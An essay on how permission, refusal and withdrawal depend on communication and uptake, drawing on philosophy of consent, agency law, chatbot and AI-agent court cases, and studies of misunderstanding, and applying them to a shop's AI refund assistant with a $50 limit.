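Bart Geurts, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on common ground, treats a commitment as something that one person has to another. He writes Cxy(p) to mean that x is committed to y to the truth of p, or to making p true. His *acceptance principle* is

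If Cxy(p), then Cyx(Cxy(p)).

x cannot have a commitment to y unless y accepts that x has it. If Fred tells Wilma that he'll mow the lawn and she replies that he must be joking, he may have made some kind of promise, but not one that she can hold him to. Accepting a commitment does not mean sharing it. If Fred says he saw a squirrel on the roof, Barney can doubt that there was a squirrel and still accept that Fred is committed to having seen one.

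If permission includes a promise not to interfere, as von Wright was inclined to think, the principle applies to the shop. Here p is "the shop will not object to refunds of up to $50". The shop cannot have this commitment to the assistant unless the assistant accepts that the shop has it. An assistant that never received the instruction has presumably not accepted this, so the shop has not yet committed itself.

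The principle is less useful for limits and orders. It implies that the assistant is committed to the shop not to refund more than $50 only if the shop accepts that commitment, which it will. The assistant therefore can't use the principle to escape the limit by refusing to accept it. But the principle doesn't show that the limit binds the assistant either, because the shop's acceptance is necessary for the commitment, not sufficient.

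### A refusal that the hearer doesn't recognize

The philosopher William Alston thought that if you ask someone for a towel and he doesn't hear, you have still asked him. McDonald replies that "I asked you" can mean only that you said the words. The same disagreement is much more serious when it is about whether someone has refused sex.

Jennifer Hornsby and Rae Langton hold that refusing requires uptake. If a woman says no and her partner does not recognize this as a refusal, on their view she has tried to refuse and failed. Langton considers the woman silenced, because she can say the word but cannot perform the act. Daniel Jacobson denies that uptake is necessary. One objection to requiring uptake is that it seems monstrous to tell the woman she did not refuse, as if that helped the man's case.

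McDonald accepts that the woman has not refused, but replies that a missing refusal is not consent. The man wrongs her both by going ahead without her consent and by failing to recognize a refusal that he should have recognized. This is a good reply about his conduct. He needed her permission and never had it, so both sides agree that he acted impermissibly. They still disagree about whether she can truthfully say "I refused", which may matter a great deal to her.

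The reply works only if the act needs permission. In a library with no rule about sketching, a reader asks whether he may sketch, but looks away before the librarian shakes her head. If sketching was weakly permitted because nobody had forbidden it, a theorist who requires uptake has to say that the reader may still sketch, because without uptake there was no refusal. On the public-record view, the librarian has just forbidden it.

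McDonald discusses a harder problem for the collaboration theory. Zoe says no to sex, and her partner, who believes that women who say no mean yes, laughs and treats her refusal as consent. Zoe is too frightened to correct her partner and goes along with it. The two conditions for an agreement seem to be met, so the theory seems to imply that she consented. McDonald responds that agreements count only when both people can take part freely. She admits that people are often not free in this way, so many utterances would not be illocutionary acts at all, and suggests that being sufficiently free may be enough. The ratification theory avoids the problem because Zoe never intended to consent. The public-record view also avoids it.

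A refusal can also fail because the speaker lacks standing, even if the hearer understands it. Caponetto (2023), in *The pragmatic structure of refusal*, argues that the standing a speaker needs depends on what she is refusing. Anyone who receives an invitation or request can decline it. But only someone with authority over a laptop, or someone acting for that person, can give or refuse permission to borrow it. If Matt sees a laptop on Clare's desk and asks to borrow it, her "no" is flawed if the laptop belongs to Anna. Matt still isn't allowed to take it, because he doesn't have Anna's permission.

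When the customer says "please refund my $120", she is asking the assistant to do something. On Caponetto's account, the assistant can therefore refuse without having any authority over the shop's money. If she asked "Can I keep the broken kettle as well?", she would be asking for permission, and the assistant would need authority from the shop to say either yes or no.

Caponetto also explains why refusing is often easier than accepting. An offer creates a conditional obligation, which becomes unconditional if the other person accepts. Refusing prevents this. If the shop offers the customer a voucher and doesn't hear her say no, it still doesn't owe her one, because she hasn't accepted.

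Caponetto doubts that this model of permission suits sex, because it treats one person as acting and the other as merely allowing it. If she is right, McDonald's reply needs to refer to missing agreement rather than missing permission.

### Orders that workers hear as requests

Quill Kukla, who has also published as Rebecca Kukla, imagines a factory floor manager called Celia. Her job gives her the authority to issue orders, and her workers know this. But they are so unused to women in authority that they hear her orders as requests. Kukla argues that Celia has in fact made requests, because the workers treat themselves as free to say no.

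Kukla aims to describe an injustice, but McDonald thinks this account makes Celia's position worse. If Celia really made a request, the workers have understood her correctly and she has nothing to correct. McDonald predicts that workers who learned what Celia had meant would say they had misunderstood her, rather than insist that she had made a request. McDonald also finds a milder version of the constitution theory in Langton's work, on which hearers can weaken an order into a request but cannot turn a greeting into a declaration of war. McDonald rejects this version too, because it still implies that Celia can perform an act she did not intend.

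The ratification theory also has the odd result that Celia has neither given an order nor made a request, because she meant to give an order and her workers did not recognize it. The workers then have no duty to do what she said, and not even the reason to do it that a request would have given them. On the collaboration theory, she has made a request if she lets their interpretation pass. If she corrects them, she has not given an order until they accept the correction.

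On the public-record view, Celia gave orders from the start. This view fits the workers' duties better. If she tells a worker to shut down a machine and he leaves it running, "I thought she was only asking" may be an excuse, though not a good one if he would have obeyed the same words from a man. But he needs an excuse only if he had a duty to shut the machine down.

Caponetto draws a distinction that helps explain why Kukla's account can still seem right. She uses "command" for an act that requires official authority, and allows "orders" to rest on the informal authority that Langton thinks hearers can grant by going along. If a general commands a private to pick up wood and the private says "No, I won't do that", the private has announced that she will disobey, but she is still obligated to do it. If Giulia orders her friend Lucy to pick up wood on a camping trip, Lucy's "no" prevents Giulia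 from acquiring any authority, and the order fails.

Celia is more like the general, because her authority comes from the factory and not from her workers' reactions. The comparison isn't exact, since the private understands that she has received a command. Kukla is surely right, though, that Celia suffers a serious loss when nobody on the factory floor responds to her authority, even if the owners would back her up.

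### A withdrawal that never arrives

Suppose the post office lost the letter withdrawing the lodger's permission to park in the garage. On the public-record view, whether he may still park there depends on when a withdrawal counts as a move. In a chess game played by email, a player who writes a message but forgets to send it has not moved. DeVault and Stone define the position by the moves that the players have exchanged, which suggests that a lost email doesn't count either, but they don't discuss the case. The withdrawal might take effect when the landlord posts the letter, when it reaches the lodger's address, or when the lodger reads it, and only the last of these requires uptake.

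On the ratification theory, the lodger keeps his permission until he understands that the landlord has withdrawn it. This seems fair if the letter was lost, but much less fair if he throws away all his landlord's letters unopened. McDonald could say that he wrongs the landlord by not reading them, but not that he never had permission, because he did.

Sbisà holds that rights last only as long as agreement supports them, which can be read in two ways. If both people must go on agreeing, the landlord can end the permission just by changing his mind. If the agreement lasts until one of them shows some sign of disagreeing, he has to do something, and it is unclear whether a letter that nobody receives is enough. Geurts's principle doesn't help, because it doesn't cover how a commitment ends.

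A case involving someone's body suggests that not every withdrawal requires uptake, even if the lodger's case makes that requirement attractive. A patient agrees to a blood test and then says "Stop" as the nurse picks up the needle, but a noisy machine drowns her out. If withdrawing consent requires uptake, she is still consenting when the needle goes in. McDonald's reply about refusals doesn't help here, because this patient did consent a minute earlier. It seems better to say that her consent ended when she said "Stop", and that the nurse has an excellent excuse.

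Caponetto describes a milder example of the same kind. On New Year's Eve in Edinburgh, a crowd sings *Auld Lang Syne* and people join hands with their neighbors. Jason has been singing along, but he pulls his hands back and shakes his head. On Caponetto's account, he tacitly agreed to hold hands by joining in, and he has now withdrawn his agreement. If the woman next to him misses this because she is watching the fireworks, and she grabs his hand, it would be strange to tell him that he still agrees because she didn't see him refuse.

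The landlord and the patient also differ in what they can do about a failed message. The landlord can phone to check that his letter arrived, and if he doesn't, the lodger can't know to move his car. The patient has little time to do anything except speak up. Her interest in deciding what happens to her body is also much stronger than the landlord's interest in getting his garage back a few days sooner.

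### Should the same rule cover all three?

These cases suggest that no single rule about uptake will work for granting, refusing and withdrawing permission. Someone who refuses a request for permission usually wants things to stay as they are, and if her refusal fails, the other person still lacks permission. But if she tries to withdraw permission and fails, the other person keeps the permission he already had.

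Granting is less clear. A neighbour leaves you a note saying you may pick her apples, but the wind blows it away before you see it. You take one anyway, believing you are stealing. This doesn't reflect well on you, but she can hardly complain about losing an apple she had tried to give you. That suggests a bare permission can take effect without uptake. On Geurts's principle, she has made no commitment to you, but someone who accepts the principle could say she has no complaint because she didn't mind you taking the apple.

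Uptake matters more when a permission comes with duties. In Sbisà's list of typical effects, acts like authorizing can give the hearer obligations as well as rights. If the shop sends its assistant a message authorizing it to handle complaints and requiring it to answer them within a day, but the message never arrives, it would be unfair to blame the assistant for missing the deadline.

In the actual refund case, the assistant received and understood the $50 limit, so the public-record view and the uptake theories agree that it may not refund $120. The customer has not recognized the limit, but the shop was not addressing her. If the assistant tells her that it can refund only $50 and she thinks it is joking, still no one has granted her the other $70.

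The views can give different results for a $120 refund if the limit was $200 until last month and the shop's message lowering it to $50 never reached the assistant. If the score is a public record that changes as soon as the shop sends a message, the assistant may not issue the refund, although nobody in the chat could know this. Under the ratification theory, it still may. The uptake requirement gives the fairer result here, because the shop could have asked its assistant to confirm the new limit, and neither the assistant nor the customer could have known there was anything to confirm.

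## When someone relies on permission that nobody gave

A student borrows Priya's bicycle because his flatmate told him she had said he could. Priya had said no such thing, so the student did not have her permission, but it would be harsh to blame him. If he bends a wheel, we also need to know whether he, the flatmate or Priya should pay for the repair.

These matters are easy to confuse because "I thought I was allowed" can be a claim to have had permission, a plea not to be blamed, or a request that somebody else pay. Philosophers who write about consent have argued mainly about the difference between having permission and having an excuse. Agency law, which deals with people who act on behalf of others, is a better source on who bears the loss.

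### Consent as a state of mind

In this literature, to consent is to give permission or waive a right. On the *mental-state view*, a person consents just by having a certain attitude, whether or not she tells anyone. Alexander, Hurd and Westen defend this view in *Consent Does Not Require Communication*, though each describes the attitude slightly differently. Heidi Hurd describes it as intending that the other person do the act, and Larry Alexander describes it as deciding that one has no moral complaint about the act.

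On this view, each person controls her own rights. If Priya is happy for the student to ride her bicycle, it seems odd to say that he violates her rights by riding it just because she never said so. In the actual case, she had not decided to let him ride it, so he rode it without permission, but he had a good excuse. If she had privately decided to let him, he would have had permission without knowing it.

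Dougherty (2021), in *The Scope of Consent*, rejects the mental-state view, partly because of a case about a joyrider. An anarchist is willing to let anyone use his property but has never said so. The joyrider breaks into the anarchist's car, drives it around and brings it back. Dougherty thinks the joyrider acted without consent. A defender of the mental-state view can reply that the joyrider behaved badly but did not violate the anarchist's rights, and people who already hold the view will probably accept that reply.

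Bolinger (2019), in *Moral Risk and Communicating Consent*, objects more strongly that nobody can see another person's attitudes. She imagines Arnold asking Beth to perform an operation that would probably improve his life but isn't strictly necessary. He can sign a form and say he understands the risks. But if his consent depends on a hidden attitude, nothing he does can assure Beth that she has permission. If he lacks the attitude, she will seriously wrong him by operating, and she may owe him compensation even though nobody could blame her. She might reasonably decline, and Arnold would then not get an operation he wanted.

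The practical problem may be small, since surgeons already accept larger risks than the risk that a patient who signed the form was secretly unwilling. But on this view Beth has only an excuse, though most people would say she had permission.

### Consent as communication

Other philosophers hold that giving consent requires communicating it. On the *successful communication view*, Priya has to make the student understand that she is permitting him to ride the bicycle. This requires uptake, so it raises the problems about people who mishear or misunderstand. Dougherty used to hold a *hybrid* view, on which consent requires both having the attitude and communicating it.

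Bolinger argues that adding communication doesn't help Beth if Arnold's intention is still necessary. Beth can hear what he says, but she cannot check that he intends to give her permission.

Requiring an intention also makes it hard to explain how much a permission covers. In *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent*, Woodard describes an owner who invites a friend to stay at her summer home and tells the friend to bring the dog. The owner thinks the dog is a golden retriever, but it is a Labrador. She never intended to permit a Labrador, so if her intention determines what the invitation covers, the friend has no permission to bring the dog. That is hard to believe, and Woodard finds it just as hard to believe if the owner privately meant to exclude Labradors.

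A defender could accept that the friend had no permission but say that nobody should blame her for bringing the dog. Woodard thinks Dougherty should have considered this reply. It is consistent, but it implies that many ordinary guests lack permission and only have a good excuse.

The student does not have permission on either the mental-state view or the communication views, since Priya neither intended to lend him the bicycle nor told him he could have it. His sincere belief affects only whether he deserves blame.

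### Dougherty's appeal to evidence

Dougherty now separates whether someone has consented from what the consent covers. To consent, a person must deliberately express her will about how somebody else behaves. She can do so by giving permission or by asking for something. For example, a woman who asks her neighbour to walk her dog consents to his taking it out of the house. She has consented even if the neighbour doesn't understand her.

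What the consent covers depends on evidence. According to Dougherty's *Due Diligence Principle*, an act falls within a person's consent if and only if

- she has given consent and has not revoked it,
- the available evidence sufficiently supports interpreting her as intending it to cover the act, and
- the evidence would still sufficiently support this after the other person had made the enquiries he ought to make.

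Evidence counts only if both people must reasonably accept that it is relevant to interpreting the consent. How much evidence is enough depends partly on the consequences of a mistake. A doctor whose patient agrees to a procedure in faltering English has to check more carefully than a guest with a dog.

On this account, the student still has no permission, however convincing his flatmate was, because Priya did nothing that could count as consent. The result could be different if she had told him to take "my bike", meaning the old one in the hall, and he had taken the new one from the shed. If the old bike belonged to her sister and he had no reason to think Priya meant that one, the evidence might support his interpretation. He would then have had permission to take the new one, although she didn't intend to give it.

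Ichikawa (2022), in *Abstract Methods, Duties of Care, and the Scope of Consent*, objects that Dougherty confuses having consent with taking enough care to find out whether one has it. Suppose you ask to use someone's back yard to meet some friends. The owner nods and says yes, but a passing train drowns out his words, and he rushes off. You can't be sure he didn't add a condition. On Dougherty's principle, the owner's consent doesn't cover the gathering, because your evidence is too weak. Ichikawa thinks the owner did consent and that you ought to check. If you don't, you are careless about the owner's rights but don't violate them.

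The principle also lets consent expand while the person who gave it does nothing. If the doctor later learns more about how the patient speaks and becomes sure that he meant to agree to a biopsy, his consent then starts to cover the biopsy. Ichikawa also imagines a foreign-trained doctor working among people who are often hostile to them. Under the principle, unless she found out whether each patient's consent extended to someone with her degree, she would be assaulting even the patients who didn't mind. This seems a serious problem for the principle, and the natural solution is to treat the duty to check as separate from consent.

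Woodard raises a different worry, about people with strong but misleading evidence of consent. Someone who is *excused* did something wrong but doesn't deserve blame, while someone who is *justified* can defend the act itself. Woodard thinks that acting on such evidence can arguably be justified, not merely excused. If so, the student might defend taking the bicycle while admitting that Priya had never lent it to him, though he would still owe her something for the wheel.

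Woodard also asks why consent has to be deliberate if it can cover things the person never meant. Dougherty admits that allowing accidental consent would be more consistent, but finds it implausible that anyone could justify sex by pointing to the other person's negligence.

### Consent given by carelessness

Bolinger accepts that a person can consent by accident. On her account of *conventional consent*, a person consents if she meets the conditions of whichever basic theory of consent is correct, or if she communicates that she has consented and doesn't cancel the message. In the second case, the other person really does have permission as long as his best available evidence doesn't undermine the message.

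Bolinger limits this with two conditions. Most people in the community must know that the behaviour signals consent and expect others to know it, and everyone must generally be able to avoid the behaviour without undue burden. Suppose a man absent-mindedly tells his flatmate to feel free to borrow his car for the weekend and says where to find the key, but doesn't mean to lend the car. Bolinger thinks that if the flatmate takes it, the owner can't complain that the flatmate took it without consent. She compares this to a promise, which is binding even when it is insincere.

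A convincing signal of permission is not enough if it came from someone other than the person whose permission is needed. In the *Mix-up* case, a nurse hands a doctor a consent form that appears to have the patient's signature and says he saw the patient sign it, but the patient neither signed the form nor agreed to the operation. If the doctor operates, nobody can blame her, but she wrongs the patient and owes the patient compensation.

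Bolinger calls the doctor's mistake a *rational error* and the flatmate's a *reasonable error*. The difference is that the car's owner caused the flatmate's mistake by giving a recognized signal, while the patient did nothing to cause the doctor's. The student is in the doctor's position, so he owes Priya for the wheel, though he may have a complaint against his flatmate.

The main objection to Bolinger is that a person can't really control her rights if she can waive them without meaning to. Bolinger replies that the person controls whether to give the signal, and that the two conditions make the signal easy to avoid. This reply is convincing for cars but less so for bodies. If a patient absent-mindedly says "Yes, go ahead" to a surgeon, it seems more important that he didn't want the operation than that he could have paid attention. Bolinger agrees that it should be very difficult to communicate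 consent accidentally.

We could also make the careless owner bear the loss without saying that he gave permission. If the flatmate scratched the car, the owner would have to pay for the repair because he caused the misunderstanding. The law uses both approaches.

### Four doctrines of agency law

An *agent* acts on behalf of a *principal*, as a salesman does for a gallery owner. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American agency law, sets out several ways an agent's act can affect the principal. Suppose Ruth owns a gallery and tells her salesman, Tom, not to sell any print for less than $300.

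An agent has **actual authority** to do something if he reasonably believes, from what the principal has communicated to him, that she wants him to do it. Tom has actual authority to sell a print for $320 but not for $250.

This is permission in the ordinary sense, but it depends on Tom's reasonable interpretation, not on Ruth's private wishes. If Ruth had written "$200" by mistake and Tom had no reason to suspect an error, he would have had actual authority to sell for $250. A refund assistant that reasonably misread "next Friday" would also be entitled to act on its interpretation, though that interpretation is mistaken on the public-record view.

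A principal can revoke actual authority, but the revocation takes effect only when the agent has notice of it. If a shop's message lowering the refund limit never reaches its assistant, the old limit remains in force. Notice requires less than uptake. An agent who has reason to know about the revocation has notice of it, so he can't keep his authority by leaving his employer's letters unopened.

A person has **apparent authority** if something the principal said or did leads a third party to reasonably believe that he has authority. Suppose Ruth introduces Tom to a buyer as her sales manager, without mentioning the minimum price. If Tom sells the buyer a print for $250, the sale binds Ruth, even if the buyer would lose nothing by giving it back. But Tom had the power to sell at that price without having Ruth's permission, so she can hold him responsible for any loss.

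A person can't create apparent authority just by claiming to have authority. If a stranger outside the gallery tells the buyer that he works for Ruth, the buyer's belief comes from the stranger, not from Ruth.

Under the doctrine of estoppel, a person may be liable for a transaction even if she never indicated that whoever made it was her agent. The third party must have justifiably changed his position for the worse because he thought the transaction was on her account. She must also have caused this belief intentionally or carelessly, or have known that people might act on it and failed to take reasonable steps to correct it. Suppose an impostor keeps taking customers' money at an unattended desk in the gallery, and Ruth hears about it but does nothing. She may be liable to those customers even though she never gave the impostor permission to sell her prints.

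A principal can ratify, or adopt, an act after somebody has done it on her behalf. Ruth can ratify the $250 sale by telling the buyer that she accepts it, or by conduct that shows she does, such as knowingly keeping the money. She isn't bound if she didn't realize that she was missing important facts. She must accept the whole sale, not just the parts she likes, and do so before it would be unfair to hold the buyer to it. The law then treats the sale as if Tom had actual authority from the start.

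### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The website's chatbot wrote that passengers who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But its message linked to a page where the airline said it did not grant the fare after travel. Moffatt relied on the chatbot, bought full-price tickets both ways, and applied within the 90 days. The airline admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but refused the refund.

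In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline argued that it was not liable for information provided by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers (2024), who decided the claim as a member of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, said that this in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, for which the airline was responsible.

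The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on the other page. Rivers replied that customers had no reason to know which part of the website was accurate, and shouldn't have to check one part against another. The airline relied on the terms of its tariff as well, but didn't provide a copy of them.

Moffatt won on the ground of negligent misrepresentation. This required Moffatt to show that

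- the airline owed them a duty of care,
- it made an untrue or misleading statement,
- it was careless in making the statement,
- Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and
- they suffered a loss as a result.

Rivers did not find that Air Canada permitted late applications, or that its chatbot had the authority to change the policy. A passenger who applied late without seeing the chatbot's message would have had no claim on this ground.

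Rivers awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 dollars with interest and tribunal fees. The damages were meant to put Moffatt where they would have been without the misleading statement. Rivers calculated them as the difference between what Moffatt had paid and what the flights would have cost at the bereavement rate. (His figures actually give 670.88 dollars, because two of his sums are each off by ten.) Moffatt received roughly what an actual right to apply late would have provided, so it is easy to mistake the compensation for permission.

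### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon's dispute with the AI company Perplexity is about who has the standing to let an AI agent into a customer's account, whereas nobody in Moffatt's case doubted that Air Canada decided its own fares. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, includes an agent called the Assistant, which can log in to an Amazon account and shop at the account holder's request. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported that Amazon sued in November 2025, accusing Perplexity of failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for a real person and of refusing to stop when asked.

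Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an American anti-hacking law that prohibits accessing a computer without authorization, and on a similar Californian law. A 2016 case between Facebook and the company Power Ventures had set a precedent that helped Amazon. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in that case that a platform could revoke a company's access even if users had voluntarily given the company their login details.

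On March 9, 2026, District Judge Maxine Chesney temporarily barred the Assistant from Amazon. Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser* quotes her as writing that Perplexity had entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". She thought Amazon was likely to win whether or not its customers had permitted the access.

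The Ninth Circuit put her order on hold a week later and vacated it on August 4. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the result depended on how the Assistant works. The Assistant takes screenshots on the user's own computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating Amazon's website. Because Perplexity's servers don't communicate directly with Amazon's, the court held that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) quotes the judges as calling the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

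The court did not decide that account holders could authorize an agent that Amazon had forbidden, because Perplexity didn't need authorization under these laws if it had not accessed Amazon's computers. The court noted that the result might differ for an AI company that had more control over its agent or whose servers contacted a website directly. It also left open claims based on contract or tort, which is the law of civil wrongs such as negligence.

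The customers may even be worse off. The court said in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users. Eric Goldman, commenting below McCarthy's post, asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against the users themselves. An account holder who believed she could send an agent into her own account might herself have broken Amazon's terms.

Amazon then asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court refused on September 10. The case has returned to the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon now accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court and relies on contract law rather than hacking law. No court has yet made a final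 ruling on whether Perplexity acted unlawfully.

Amazon had also just blocked Muse, an AI assistant made by Meta. Muse's users saw a message that access by an unauthorized agent violated the Conditions of Use, which Amazon's customers had agreed to. On Bolinger's account, clicking "I agree" is a good signal of agreement, since nearly everyone knows what it signals. It is less clear that customers can reasonably be expected to know that the conditions exclude AI agents.

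### Three sources for the customer's mistake

The customer in the refund case got the $200 limit from a stranger's forum post, but she could have had a better source. Her source matters less while the assistant is still deciding whether to pay her, because apparent authority would bind the shop to a refund the assistant approved but would not oblige the assistant to approve one. Suppose, then, that the assistant mistakenly writes "Your $120 refund is approved", and the shop tries to cancel the refund.

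The *Restatement* treats computer programs as tools of the people who use them, not as agents, so its doctrines apply to the assistant only by analogy with a human clerk. These doctrines would affect the refund as follows.

| Doctrine | Did the assistant have permission to refund $120? | What is the position between the shop and the customer? |
|---|---|---|
| Actual authority | Yes | The refund binds the shop |
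| Ratification | Not at the time, but the law treats it as if it had | The refund binds the shop |
| Apparent authority | No | The refund binds the shop |
| Estoppel | No | The shop is liable because she relied on the refund to her cost |
| Negligent misrepresentation | No | The shop compensates her for her loss |

If her belief came only from the forum post, she can't trace it to the shop. But she could argue that the shop had put the assistant in charge of refunds, and that an ordinary customer would trust its approval. This might be enough for apparent authority, and the argument would apply equally to a customer who had never seen the post. If the post had instead explained how to trick the assistant into exceeding its limit, her belief in its authority would hardly be reasonable. For estoppel, she might show that the shop knew the post was misleading customers and ignored it, and that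 she threw away the goods because she was counting on the refund.

She would have a much stronger case if the shop's help page still said the assistant could refund up to $200. The page is the shop's statement, and customers can't be expected to know it is out of date. The assistant's approval would bind the shop, even though it exceeded the $50 limit in the assistant's instructions. If the assistant had refused, as it should have, she might still have had a complaint like Moffatt's, provided she had bought the goods because of the page.

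The help page could give the assistant actual authority only if the assistant could reasonably treat it as an instruction. The assistant might reasonably do so if the shop had told it to follow the help pages and had set no limit in its private instructions, but not if it also has a specific instruction to stop at $50.

Suppose, finally, that the assistant had told her the week before that its limit was $200. A human clerk can't enlarge his authority by misdescribing it, though his position in the shop may make his description believable. If a court instead treated the assistant as part of the shop's website, as Rivers treated Air Canada's chatbot, the assistant's message would count as the shop's own statement. The shop might then have to pay for any loss she suffered by relying on it.

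Even so, the assistant should not treat last week's message as permission to refund $120 this week. Otherwise it could raise its own limit by misstating it. It can tell her that the earlier message was wrong and pass her complaint to the shop, which can approve the full amount.

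## How often people and AI models miss the mismatch, and what repairs it

The assistant can correct the customer only because it has noticed that she is mistaken. Stalnaker expected people to usually notice such differences, but Peet doubted it. Measurements of how often people miss them vary widely, partly because only some experiments let people question each other.

### How people check that a listener has understood

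Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, discuss a recorded conversation in which a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he says "yeah", and only then does she answer "no". Clark and Brennan argue that he had not succeeded in asking her anything until she showed that she had understood. They call the joint work of establishing that understanding *grounding*.

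In their model, a contribution to a conversation has two phases. One person presents some words, and the other accepts them by giving evidence of having understood. The two people stop when both believe the listener has understood well enough for their current purposes, so a nod may be enough for a coffee order but not for a bank transfer.

Clark and Brennan think that speakers look for positive evidence that they have been understood, whereas many theories, including Stalnaker's, assume that a speaker can take silence as success. Usually the evidence is that the listener keeps paying attention, says something like "uh huh", or makes a suitable next move. Suppose a manager tells a clerk that he can leave early on Friday. If the clerk asks whether three o'clock would be all right, she learns more than she would from a nod, because a clerk who had misheard the day might have started packing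 up instead.

People can stop checking once someone makes a suitable next move, because that move counts as evidence of understanding and doesn't need a separate reply. Otherwise the checking might go on forever, since every confirmation could itself be misunderstood. In one of Clark and Brennan's examples, a caller gives a book's number as "F six two". The other person repeats it, the caller says "yes", and the other person moves the conversation on by saying "thanks very much".

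People also try to keep their joint effort low, so they tend to repeat numbers word for word and answer most other things with "okay". This is efficient, but the same "okay" can mean that the listener has heard, has understood, agrees, or is giving permission.

*The Extreme Illusion of Understanding* (2022) describes a phone call between a man named Y. Bassok and a travel agent. When she asked for his first initial, he said "Y". She heard "why?" and explained that she needed it for the reservation. He realized the mistake, told her that Y was the initial, and spelled out his surname. She answered "OK", but the ticket she sent was for "Y. Bass". She had apparently heard the last two letters of his surname as "OK".

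People often correct each other. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (Abbaschian, 2026) cites research in which somebody started a repair about once every 1.4 minutes. It also cites a finding that people are less likely to start one when they know they are talking to an artificial agent. A customer may therefore be less likely to question an odd answer from an AI assistant than from a human clerk.

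### Speakers who think they were clear

Repair rates leave out the misunderstandings that people miss. *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness* (Keysar and Henly, 2002) tested how often speakers miss them. Forty speakers each tried to convey assigned meanings of ambiguous sentences, such as "Angela killed the man with the gun", in which either Angela or the man might have the gun. The speakers knew that the sentences were ambiguous, and after each one they guessed whether the listener had understood.

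Speakers thought they had succeeded 72% of the time, but listeners understood only 61% of the time. According to the essay *Illusion of Transparency*, speakers thought they had succeeded in 46% of the cases where the listener had misunderstood. They thought they had failed in only 12% of the cases where the listener had understood. For every 100 sentences, these figures imply roughly the following:

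| | Speaker thought the listener understood | Speaker thought the listener did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listener understood | 54 | 7 | 61 |
| Listener misunderstood | 18 | 21 | 39 |
| Total | 72 | 28 | 100 |

So speakers who thought they had been clear were wrong about a quarter of the time. Schonwlad, in *Researchers show people overestimate ability to effectively communicate ambiguous information*, and the student newspaper Chicago Maroon both put this at 46%, but that does not fit the other figures.

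Another 37 people listened to recordings, knowing what each speaker had meant. They expected listeners to understand 56% of the time, slightly less often than they did. Keysar and Henly concluded that speaking itself makes people overconfident, perhaps because speakers know which pauses and stresses they are using to make their meaning clear. Listeners were no better at noticing misunderstandings, and were as confident when they had misunderstood as when they had understood.

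*The Extreme Illusion of Understanding* describes a similar experiment with 120 pairs of Mandarin speakers, who sat back to back. Each speaker tried to convey one of four meanings of a phrase such as "What have you been up to?", which could be a friendly question or an accusation of infidelity. Listeners chose the right meaning 44% of the time but thought they had done so 85% of the time. In 61% of the rounds, speaker and listener both believed they had succeeded, and in 48% of those rounds they were both wrong.

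The researchers then played the recordings to Americans who knew no Chinese. These listeners chose correctly 35% of the time, when guessing would have given 25%, but thought they had been right 65% of the time. Sharing more of a language does not necessarily help people judge their own understanding. In *Can Italians Understand Spanish?* (2026), Italian speakers overestimated their understanding of Spanish more than their understanding of a distant Chinese dialect.

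These experiments used deliberately ambiguous sentences and did not let listeners ask questions, so they probably exaggerate how often people miss a mismatch in ordinary conversation. They are a better guide to a written instruction, a voicemail or a notice on a wall. The shop wrote its instructions before any customer arrived, so if it thinks "refunds up to $50" is perfectly clear, that is weak evidence that the assistant has understood.

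Conversation does not always solve the problem, even when people can ask questions and have good reason to. *The Extreme Illusion of Understanding* cites a study of hospital interns handing over patients at the end of a shift. For 60% of the patients, the incoming intern did not identify what the departing intern considered the most important information, though both thought the handover had gone well.

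### Two maps with different landmarks

In the *MapTask*, a collection of 128 conversations recorded in Scotland, one person describes a route on a map and another tries to draw it. They cannot see each other's maps, which differ in places. In *Grounded Misunderstandings in Asymmetric Dialogue*, Li, Gatt and Poesio (2025) used GPT-5 to work out which landmark the speaker meant and which one the listener had in mind for each of about 13,000 landmark mentions.

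Zhu, Rim and Pustejovsky (2026), in *From Propositional to Perceptual Asymmetry*, give the resulting rates:

| How the maps differ | Example | Mentions misunderstood |
|---|---|---|
| They do not differ | Both show the same landmark | 0.2% |
| The name differs | "Cliffs" on one, "sandstone cliffs" on the other | 1.4% |
| One map lacks the landmark | Only one person's map shows it | 3.2% |
| One map shows it twice | Two parked vans on one, one on the other | 12.0% |
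| All mentions | | 1.8% |

Overall, this supports Stalnaker. People who could ask questions misunderstood very few mentions, even though half the landmarks differed in some way. When someone changed their mind about which landmark the other meant, there was nearly always a check or clarification nearby. Zhu and colleagues found only 15 exceptions.

Duplicated landmarks are worrying because a follower whose map shows one parked van has no reason to ask which van the guide means, even when the guide's map shows two. Of 108 series of mentions of such landmarks, 37% contained at least one misunderstanding. In 39%, the partners reached agreement and later lost it, usually because a new mention brought back an ambiguity they had already resolved.

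Permissions can be duplicated in the same way. Suppose a shop has one refund limit for each item and another for each order, but its assistant knows of only one. If a manager writes "use the refund limit" without saying which one she means, the assistant has no reason to ask. Even if they clear up the misunderstanding for one order, it may recur with the next.

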